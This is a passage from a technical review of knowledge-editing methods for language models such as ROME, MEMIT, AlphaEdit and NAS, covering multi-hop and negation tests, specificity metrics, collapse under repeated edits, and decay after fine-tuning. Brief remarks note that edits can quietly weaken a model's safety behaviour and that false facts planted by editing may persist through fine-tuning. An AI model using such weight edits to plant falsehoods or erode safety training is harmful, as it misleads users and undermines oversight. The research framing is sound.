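Accuracy improved substantially when the model wrote out the intermediate facts before answering. So an edited model can state the new fact and reason from what it wrote, but has trouble using the fact without stating it. These early results come from a 6-billion-parameter model and don't show how far models trained to reason at length in writing would avoid the problem.

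The edited fact's position in the chain should matter for ROME and MEMIT because they write at the last token of the subject's name. Suppose an edit changes the prime minister of the United Kingdom. A question about where the UK's prime minister was born contains the name, so the edited layer receives the right key. But if the question asks who leads the country where Stonehenge stands, the model has to work out "United Kingdom" internally, and it may do so in layers above the edited one, too late for the edit to take effect.

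*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J separately on 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second. It also tries writing the same fact into several layers, which might help if the second lookup happens too late.

Newer models still have this difficulty. Huang and colleagues corrected mistakes the models had made, then asked questions of two to six hops about the corrected facts. Putting the fact in the prompt improved accuracy slightly, while the other methods mostly left the models less accurate than before editing. The unedited models had already answered some of these questions correctly despite getting the underlying fact wrong, probably because they had memorized the final answers. PropMEND did better, though mainly on familiar material.

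### Negated and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues suspected that an edit does little more than make the model produce a certain word after a certain name. They compared editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both procedures search for the smallest change that yields a chosen output, and neither requires the change to be meaningful.

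Their test uses negation. One edit in CounterFact changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. An edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else. The group also ran the reverse experiment, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the plain one.

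They tested MEMIT and eight of its successors, though not ROME or MEND, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B produced the edit's target word after MEMIT:

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
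| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The values in the second and fourth columns should be close to zero, but on three datasets they are mostly above 60%. The results in the last column fit especially poorly with the idea that an edit inserts a fact. After the group edited the model to complete "is not" with "English", the model usually completed "is" with "English" too.

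The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's claim that every method collapsed on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited model gave the forbidden answer after "is not" only 6.2% of the time. The paper also doesn't report how unedited models handle negation. If an unedited Llama often completes "is not" with "French", the edited model's "English" may reflect an existing weakness with "not", in which case the edited fact behaves just like a known one.

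MEMIT's design also explains much of the result without assuming a hidden shortcut. In a left-to-right model, the state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so the edited layers return the same value in both cases. Only the later layers can account for the negation. When the edit prompt itself contains "is not", any value that makes "English" more probable can satisfy the search, including one that associates Darrieux with English.

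A second test presented each edit as a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and checked whether the model labeled it true. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B labeled 64.6% of the CounterFact statements and 32.8% of the MQuAKE statements true. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 37.3% and 14.9%. Efficacy scores for the same edits ranged from 69.9% to 98.2%.

The group's choice of cases lowers these figures. They left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it had called true before and false after. The gap still seems too large for this alone to explain, and HalluEditBench also found weak results on yes-or-no questions.

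### Edits that fail when a user gives an instruction

ROME and MEMIT usually edit with an unfinished statement, whereas people mostly address chat models with questions and requests. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, a different group, tested whether edits survive that change of form. They wrote several facts about each subject into two models, then put 2,000 requests to them:

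| Efficacy on requests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| RoSE (their method) | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Some of MEMIT's problems come from conflicts between facts that share a key. Models edited with MEMIT-Merge, which uses one shared value per subject, could recall the facts in their original wording but still failed on about a quarter of the requests.

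To explain this, the group compared two distances. The first is how far a change of wording moves the edit's effect on the layer's output:

D = ‖ΔW(k′ − k)‖

Here ΔW is the weight change, k is the subject's key in the editing prompt and k′ is its key in the request. The second distance, R, is how much random noise can be added to the value vector before the model stops answering the original prompt correctly. An edit should still work when the prompt is reworded if D is smaller than R. For a single fact in Qwen2.5-7B, R averaged 92.9. With several facts about one subject, R fell to an average of 23.3, because one value vector has to meet several unrelated requirements, while D averaged 26.1.

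The keys changed little with the wording (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.92), so the weight change must magnify small differences. The group attributes this to C, the covariance of ordinary keys. Multiplying by the inverse of C strengthens directions that are rare among ordinary keys, and rewording may shift a key in one of those directions. Replacing C with the identity matrix lowered D to 17.4. RoSE makes this replacement and also searches for values that work in several wordings.

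The wide margin for single facts suggests that they should mostly survive an added instruction. Yang and colleagues' controlled study supports this, since adding an instruction lowered ROME's score by only 5.5 points. The failure therefore occurs mainly when several edits concern the same subject. It is severe on harder material, though. On facts about people drawn from long conversations, even RoSE raised Qwen2.5-7B's word overlap with the right answers only from 11.3 to 21.9 out of 100.

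Removing C is also risky, because ROME and MEMIT use it to protect the model's other knowledge. RoSE's specificity score on Qwen2.5-7B was 63.3%, compared with 64.3% for the unedited model, but this type of score can miss a great deal of damage. The test evidently compares the model's answers with reference answers rather than with its own answers before editing, because the unedited model would otherwise score 100%.

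### Measuring what an edit leaves alone

In their 2026 paper, Liu, Xu and colleagues showed how much such scores miss. They proposed comparing the edited model with its unedited self. For each unrelated question, they take the k tokens that each version considers most likely to come next and calculate the overlap:

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions for which the most likely next token stays the same. The tester doesn't need a reference answer and never feeds the model part of one.

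The group then wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in a single MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight that protects old keys. A smaller λ gives less protection, so a good specificity score should fall with it:

| λ | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
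| 15,000 (the common setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

On CounterFact, the usual score moved by less than three points, while the share of most likely next tokens that stayed the same fell by more than 20 points. On zsRE, the usual score rose after editing, but at the common setting MEMIT changed the most likely next token for more than half of the unrelated questions.

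A token can change without the model losing a fact. Training on thousands of short answers may lead the model to begin with the answer instead of a phrase such as "The answer is". The zsRE results show some sign of this, as exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The new measure is therefore better at detecting a change in behaviour than at showing whether the change matters. It also covers only the first token after the question, a limitation the group acknowledges.

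The older scores are nevertheless a poor basis for choosing an editor. The group ranked ten methods by specificity on CounterFact and again on zsRE. The two rankings were practically unrelated when based on the teacher-forced and two-way comparison scores (a correlation of −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). When based on unchanged top tokens, they had a correlation of 0.97.

### The objection from belief revision

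Testing an edit's consequences requires a list of what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such a list is often impossible to write. They think editing raises the same problems as belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should fit new information into existing beliefs. Philosophers have worked on these problems for decades without settling on one theory.

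One problem is that a new fact can be true in many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The statement doesn't determine what probability an edited model should assign to Obama being American. Ordinary edits have the same problem. An edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

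The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs and on where the information came from. A typical edit, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. It could mean that the tower was moved or that it was never in Seattle. These readings have different consequences for Seattle's history, so anyone who writes a portability test has to choose one, usually without saying so.

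Extreme edits make it even harder to say what else the model should believe. If a model were edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, nobody could say what it should then believe about the Apollo missions or the history of the solar system. Still, people might want to be able to correct any belief in a model, however central, and they would need to test their tools on hard cases.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model may imitate different speakers in different contexts instead of holding one set of beliefs, or it may work more like a database that people maintain. A few steps of training on one sentence also might not trigger the model's process for revising beliefs, if it has one.

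"Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" tests edits in a setting where the right answer is known. The study trained a transformer from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata facts, then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability each related statement should have after an edit. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these values, so the edits failed to spread properly to related statements even where the consequences were well defined.

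Defenders of ROME can reply that its developers offered it mainly as a probe of how models store facts, and a probe doesn't have to produce a coherent set of beliefs. If changing one matrix makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris across many wordings, researchers learn something about that matrix, even if the model still gives dollars as the currency visitors use there. Hase and colleagues count Meng and colleagues among those who want edited models to stay logically consistent, but the ROME experiments covered only simple associations.

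The reply works less well for MEND and MEMIT, whose developers presented them as ways to keep models up to date, with prime ministers and election winners as examples. It doesn't fully defend ROME either, because a probe of factual storage has to insert something that works like a fact. If further tests showed that models edited with ROME, like those edited with MEMIT, often still give the inserted answer when "not" is added to the prompt, ROME's edits would be evidence of how a layer links a name to a word. That may be only part of how a model knows where the Space Needle is.

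## Damage from repeated edits and attempts to prevent it

Most of the tests described so far made each edit to a fresh copy of the model or made all the edits in one batch. But facts change at different times, so an editor that keeps a model up to date has to work on weights it has already changed. Meng and colleagues saw ROME deteriorate on GPT-J after a few dozen successive edits. From 2024 onwards, other groups tested much longer sequences of edits to see what fails and when.

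### Gradual and sudden forgetting

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time. For ROME, they used four random samples of 1,000 facts. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit was meant to overwrite an earlier one. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether new edits worked, how many earlier edits the model still recalled, and how well it did on four ordinary language tasks, such as recognizing paraphrases.

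At first almost every ROME edit succeeded, but specificity fell steadily, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its scores on the language tasks slipped. Then, after as few as 100 edits in some samples and as many as 1,000 in others, a single edit made the model lose a large number of earlier edits at once and left it unable to do the language tasks. Further edits also began to fail.

The group called these *disabling edits*. On average, they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. A disabling edit did the same damage when it was the first edit made to a model, so the sudden collapse under ROME didn't depend on earlier edits.

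MEMIT lasted longer: when the group wrote 2,000 facts into GPT-J, again one at a time, sudden forgetting began after about 1,400. Before that point, MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, though more of its new edits failed. The facts that triggered the collapse did not cause one when written first, so in MEMIT's case the damage had built up over the earlier edits. GPT-J kept its language skills for most of the sequence, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed. MEND lost its earlier edits almost immediately. Constrained fine-tuning retained only a handful of edits at any time, although it never caused a sudden collapse.

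### A fault in ROME's code

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) confirmed that a single ROME edit can make a model collapse, which it defined as perplexity rising above 1,000 on ordinary text. It found such edits in the CounterFact dataset for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B.

The cause is the mismatch in ROME's released code between the averaged key, k, and the key from the plain prompt, k°:

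D = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk°)

With k in both places the denominator is always positive, but with two different keys it can be almost zero.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues worked out which subjects cause this. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of them were single words at the very start of the prompt. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and in these models its internal state looks quite unlike that of any later token. A random passage in front of the name turns it into an ordinary token, so k and k° hardly resemble each other. Llama and Mistral models put a special token at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. (Llama-2-7B also had 21 problem cases of its own, with subjects ending in a full stop, which nobody has explained.)

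Using k throughout prevents the collapse. These are the highest perplexities on each model's problem cases:

| Model | Before editing | Released ROME code | Consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

However, most of these edits still fail after the repair. Efficacy on the problem cases was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J, because the edit had stored the fact under k, while the test prompt still began with the subject and so produced k°. Putting a random passage before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% in both models, but users can't be expected to do that.

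In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues tested the repaired code on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J:

| Edits to GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, repaired code | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| In sequence, released code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| In sequence, repaired code | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

Most of the lost efficacy came from the fault in the code. Meng and colleagues' comparison with MEMIT, in which ROME ended at chance level after 10,000 edits, therefore probably understated ROME's performance. But specificity was still 21 points lower when edits were made in sequence than when they were made separately. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines at scale and that the updates keep getting larger, which they consider a limitation of ROME itself.

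Stricter scoring makes the remaining damage look worse. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) ran long sequences of edits and counted an edit as successful only if the model's answer matched the new fact. ROME scored 4.2% on zsRE with both the original code and the repair.

### Why the remaining damage builds up

Within a batch, MEMIT limits the disturbance to overlapping keys. But its formula assumes that the current matrix still fits the old facts, which is no longer true after the first batch, so later batches protect outputs that have already drifted. *LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tracked the total drift on a sample of ordinary keys in Llama-3-8B. The drift rose steadily with existing editors over 10,000 edits, by which time the model had lost nearly all its ability on other tasks.

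The edited weights also grow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derived the growth for a simple rank-one edit that ignores C:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The edit changes what W does along the direction of k and leaves the rest unchanged, so ‖W‖² grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the small example from the ROME section, replacing the value (1, 1) with (1, 3) while ignoring C raises the sum from 2 to 6.

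New values tended to be longer than old ones, and they got longer as the matrix grew. This makes sense because the search for a new value starts from the layer's current output, so larger weights lead to larger values, which enlarge the weights again. In sequences of MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the growth was close to exponential. This feedback loop could turn a long, gradual decline into a sudden collapse without any disabling edit. The exact rate may not carry over to standard MEMIT, because Liu and colleagues left C out of both the derivation and these experiments.

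Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured how this growth affects the rest of the model. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the edited matrices had more than ten times their original norm. As a result, the edited layers' outputs began to outweigh those of the other layers. Layer 8's share of the total size of all outputs rose from 1% to almost 40%, and the five edited layers together supplied 85%. The group calls this "importance hacking" and thinks it is part of the reason the edits succeed. That fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit works by overriding what other layers contribute.

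Edits can also distort how a model represents related things. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. Each fact stated which entity lay one to four steps from another, clockwise or anticlockwise. The model's internal representations of the entities formed matching rings, which helped it infer facts it had never seen. When they used ROME to give one entity a new neighbour, the representations of many other entities also moved out of place, and sometimes the whole ring disappeared. The damage increased with the distance between the old and new neighbours.

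They found similar distortion in Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week. Most facts are much less tightly structured than these, so this distortion probably explains only part of the damage in ordinary models. But it suggests that CounterFact's false facts, which are often far from the truth, may do more harm than realistic updates.

### AlphaEdit: changes that ordinary keys don't notice

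MEMIT has to balance accuracy on new facts against accuracy on old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off by allowing only weight changes that have no effect on a large sample of ordinary keys. The method has four steps:

1. Record 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, make them the columns of K₀, and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the ordinary keys use it.
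3. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. With the remaining directions as the columns of U, compute the projection matrix P = UUᵀ.
4. Multiply every proposed weight change D by P before adding it to W.

P removes nearly everything from an ordinary key, so PK₀ is close to zero and

(W + DP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The layer's outputs for the sampled keys therefore stay almost the same whatever D is. AlphaEdit no longer needs a term for old facts and chooses D to minimize

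‖(W + DP)K − V‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖²

As in MEMIT, K and V hold the new keys and values. The second term keeps the change small. The third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ. With R = V − WK, the solution is

DP = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Suppose keys have three numbers, and the third is always zero in ordinary keys. For the new key (1, 1, 1), P leaves just (0, 0, 1), so the edit can act only through the third number and doesn't change the outputs for ordinary keys. If this is the first edit, the formula moves the new key's output halfway from the old value to the new one, because the size penalty prevents it from going all the way.

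AlphaEdit could not make an edit in the two-number example from the ROME section, because the ordinary keys there use both directions. The problem is milder in real models, where ordinary keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.01 instead of zero. Their proof that preserved facts stay unchanged is exact only for a cutoff of zero.

They wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into three models, in batches of 100:

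| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 598 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |

On the two older models, MEMIT already wrote most facts successfully, and AlphaEdit mainly reduced the damage. On Llama-3-8B, editing failed with MEMIT but succeeded with AlphaEdit. The model also kept its scores on six general tests through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while other editors had brought them close to zero by about 2,000. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to MEMIT and two later editors raised their editing scores by 28% on average and their general test scores by 43%.

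AlphaEdit still damaged neighbouring facts, with specificity on Llama-3-8B falling more than 20 points from 89.5% before editing. The key for a neighbouring subject can overlap with the edited key in the directions where the projection P still allows changes.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Efficacy on CounterFact changed as follows:

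| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe, since 5,000 more edits should not repair a broken model. The researchers say it may be an artifact of the evaluation. The low GPT-2 XL figure is also in doubt, because Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured 88.6% for AlphaEdit on the same model after 10,000 edits. The two groups roughly agree on Llama-3-8B (69.4% and 72.7%), so AlphaEdit's performance does decline on that model, but the table is poor evidence that the models share a breaking point at 5,000 edits.

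Results on general tests are more consistent for Llama-3-8B. After 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. After roughly 5,000 edits, it also did much worse on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Someone who edits only facts could therefore weaken a model's safety training without noticing.

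Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits. A fault in the released text-generation code explained the unedited models' poor scores, but fixing it did not make the edited models coherent. They couldn't determine whether another software fault or the editing itself caused the incoherence.

AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the hidden state, so an edit may change the hidden state by more or less than AlphaEdit calculated. The method also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but the unedited model had scored close to chance too, which suggests a problem with the test.

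### Editors for ten thousand edits and more

Lifelong editing means applying thousands of updates to the same model. Several recent methods for it use MEMIT's basic approach with changes meant to stop the weights or outputs from drifting.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues noticed that editors make new facts implausibly certain. Unedited GPT-2 XL gives facts it knows an average probability of 39%, but AlphaEdit's facts got 98%. Their editor, ENCORE, stops searching for a value as soon as the new object is the most probable answer in every context used for the search. It also penalizes growth in the weights, which adds one term to MEMIT's formula:

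D = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

A larger λₙ allows less growth. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, ENCORE scored 73.7 overall and MEMIT scored 50.1. The model edited with ENCORE did about as well on other tasks as it had before editing. On GPT-2 XL, ENCORE scored 74.6 and MEMIT 74.2, so there was little reason to think MEMIT needed fixing based on that model alone.

LyapLock limits the average drift for ordinary keys. It keeps a running tally that rises when drift exceeds the limit, and the higher the tally, the more weight the next edit gives to preserving old facts. It also compares the layer's outputs with the original model's rather than the already edited model's, so an update can reverse earlier drift. After 10,000 edits, its efficacy averaged 94.4% across three models and two datasets, compared with 82.5% for AlphaEdit, the next best method. Wang and colleagues report that models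 kept their general abilities even after 20,000 edits.

The strongest results of 2026 for single edits in a row may be those of Liu and colleagues. Their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), breaks the feedback loop by giving every new value the same length before writing it:

v ← τv / ‖v‖

The constant τ is the typical length of a new value in the unedited model. The rescaling takes one line of code and keeps the vector's direction, which is apparently enough to express the fact. The group wrote all 20,877 facts in their version of CounterFact, one at a time:

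| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-J | NAS | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NAS | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

MEMIT was at chance level on all three models. NAS largely prevented lost edits on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, but specificity still fell 23 and 29 points from its level before editing. Controlling the size of the weights evidently doesn't stop facts with overlapping keys from interfering with each other. NAS generalized slightly worse than AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B.

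Early edits can even help later ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that standardize the vectors used to compute each update, using a mean and standard deviation calculated over all edits so far. Both editors collapsed without this step. When it was included, the researchers wrote 20,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 steps, and the second half of the facts was written more successfully after the first half than when editing started at the midpoint. Ma and colleagues attribute this to early edits improving the estimates of the mean and standard deviation. They also proved that successive updates become nearly perpendicular, and so interfere less, if the statistics being estimated drift more and more slowly.

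Their StableEdit method therefore starts with warm-up edits. But the benefit may depend on writing many facts per step. When Liu and colleagues wrote CounterFact into Llama-3-8B one fact at a time, efficacy was only 60.1% for UltraEdit and 65.4% for RLEdit.

Other groups leave the weights unchanged, as SERAC did, so that damage from repeated edits doesn't accumulate. Jung and colleagues built LightEdit, which stores new facts as text, adds the relevant ones to the prompt and makes the first token of the old answer less likely. In their tests with long sequences of CounterFact edits, LightEdit gave the new answer 99.7% of the time and preserved 97.8% of unrelated answers, compared with 71.4% and 53.3% for AlphaEdit.

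### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job after someone else has trained, and perhaps edited, it. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether edits survive this. They edited models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned them on 170,000 commonsense questions. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. A variant of LoRA called DoRA usually gave similar results. The table shows efficacy for 10,000 zsRE edits:

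| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits. LoRA did more damage in GPT-J, while full fine-tuning did more in Llama-2-7B. AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's. Edits lasted better when there were fewer of them. With 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, efficacy fell only from 99.1% to 88.8% after LoRA.

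Some of the decline may come from a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of the edited facts. The fine-tuning data were multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, whereas zsRE answers are names or dates. Llama-2-7B's 14.0% is well below the 37.5% that Huang and colleagues measured on zsRE for the same model before any editing, so fine-tuning must have affected more than the edits.

CounterFact's looser comparison is less sensitive to the form of the answer, and most edits on GPT-J passed it. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the efficacy of 10,000 MEMIT edits from 99.1% to 94.3%. On GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning hardly affected MEMIT's edits (79.2% before, 78.0% after) but cut AlphaEdit's from 92.9% to 21.9%, about the score of an unedited model. It isn't clear why the same training affected the two methods' edits so differently.

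A model that loses an edit doesn't necessarily return to its original answer. When asked where Laurent Cars was employed, one model answered Paris originally, Philadelphia after the edit, and London after fine-tuning. In the examples the researchers read, common answers such as "English" tended to survive, while rare ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear.

Editing also made later fine-tuning less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons, the edited model did worse on the commonsense tasks than an unedited model given the same fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes an edited model may have to correct its facts again, but can't count on fine-tuning to remove false facts planted in it.

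## Larger models and frontier laboratories

Most of the editing experiments described so far used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger ones. A larger model has wider layers, so the keys of different facts can overlap less. It also has more layers adding to the hidden state, so an edit to a single layer has to outweigh more contributions from other layers. The original papers don't show which effect is stronger. ROME's overall score on CounterFact rose slightly from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT's fell slightly from GPT-J to GPT-NeoX.

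### Whether size protects a model from damage

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), at two universities in Guangzhou and Hong Kong, tried to isolate the effect of size in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* They used Pythia, a family of models with the same basic design in many sizes. They wrote up to 100 CounterFact facts into each model, one after another, then gave it four general tests. Their conclusion was that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but their own MMLU scores don't bear this out:

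| Model | Before editing | After 10 ROME edits | After 50 ROME edits | After 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 28.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 26.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 25.9% |

After ten ROME edits, the 1-billion-parameter model still had its full MMLU score, while the 12-billion-parameter model had lost nine tenths of its own. Even the smaller model was damaged, though, because its score on another of the four tests had fallen from 25.4% to 0.5%. After 50 edits, every model's MMLU score was close to zero. MEMIT did little harm at any size, and Li and colleagues themselves say that its effect seems not to depend on size. (The MEMIT results for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are identical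 on all four tests, so one set is probably a copying error.)

MMLU is also a poor test for these models. The unedited models scored only about 25%, which is what guessing would score on its four-option questions. The test could therefore show only whether a model still produced an answer in the expected form. Since every model received the same facts, a single edit that disables a model, like those Gupta and colleagues found, could explain the early collapses.

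Larger models showed no advantage in comparisons between families either. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL kept its original MMLU score of 21.0%, though its score on a second general test halved. Llama-2-7B, more than four times as large, scored zero on every test after 500 edits. With PMET, a related editor, Llama-2-7B kept its MMLU score through 1,000 edits, but Mistral-7B, a model of the same size, fell to zero after 20. Differences between families, or in how well the editor's settings suited them, evidently mattered more than the number of parameters. After 10,000 edits in a row, the Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL models that the group tested all produced empty strings or random characters.

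Li and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly, but the evidence is again mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 14.4% to 9.9%, while its chat version's fell only from 20.3% to 18.5%. But the same number of edits lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score from 62.3% to 24.6%, and its instruction-tuned version's from 53.5% to zero. The ROME results for the Llama chat model can't settle the question because the group may have tested the wrong model. Even after one edit, the results nearly match the base model's, when they should still have been close to the chat model's own higher score.

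Some apparent gains in safety were misleading too. On ToxiGen, where a model labels statements as hateful or harmless, several heavily edited models scored 56.7%, higher than before editing. Others scored 43.3%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if some broken models labeled every statement hateful and the others labeled every statement harmless.

### Edits to models of up to 123 billion parameters

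Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon, William & Mary and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, covered a much wider range of sizes in *KnowledgeSmith*. They edited 13 models from six families. The largest were Llama-3-70B and a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is about six times the size of GPT-NeoX. They mainly used AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component.

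They changed one fact at a time, such as the year scientists discovered DNA's double helix, and gave the editor between 1 and 10,000 examples built around it. They then asked multiple-choice questions at three levels: broad questions about the subject, questions about its role in the field, and narrow questions about details. They measured damage with MMLU questions from unrelated subjects.

Smaller models changed their answers after only a few examples, while larger models needed more but kept unrelated knowledge more stable. If this pattern is general, editing would be less attractive for large models. ROME's appeal was that it could write a fact from a single statement, and preparing thousands of examples to correct one date would be impractical.

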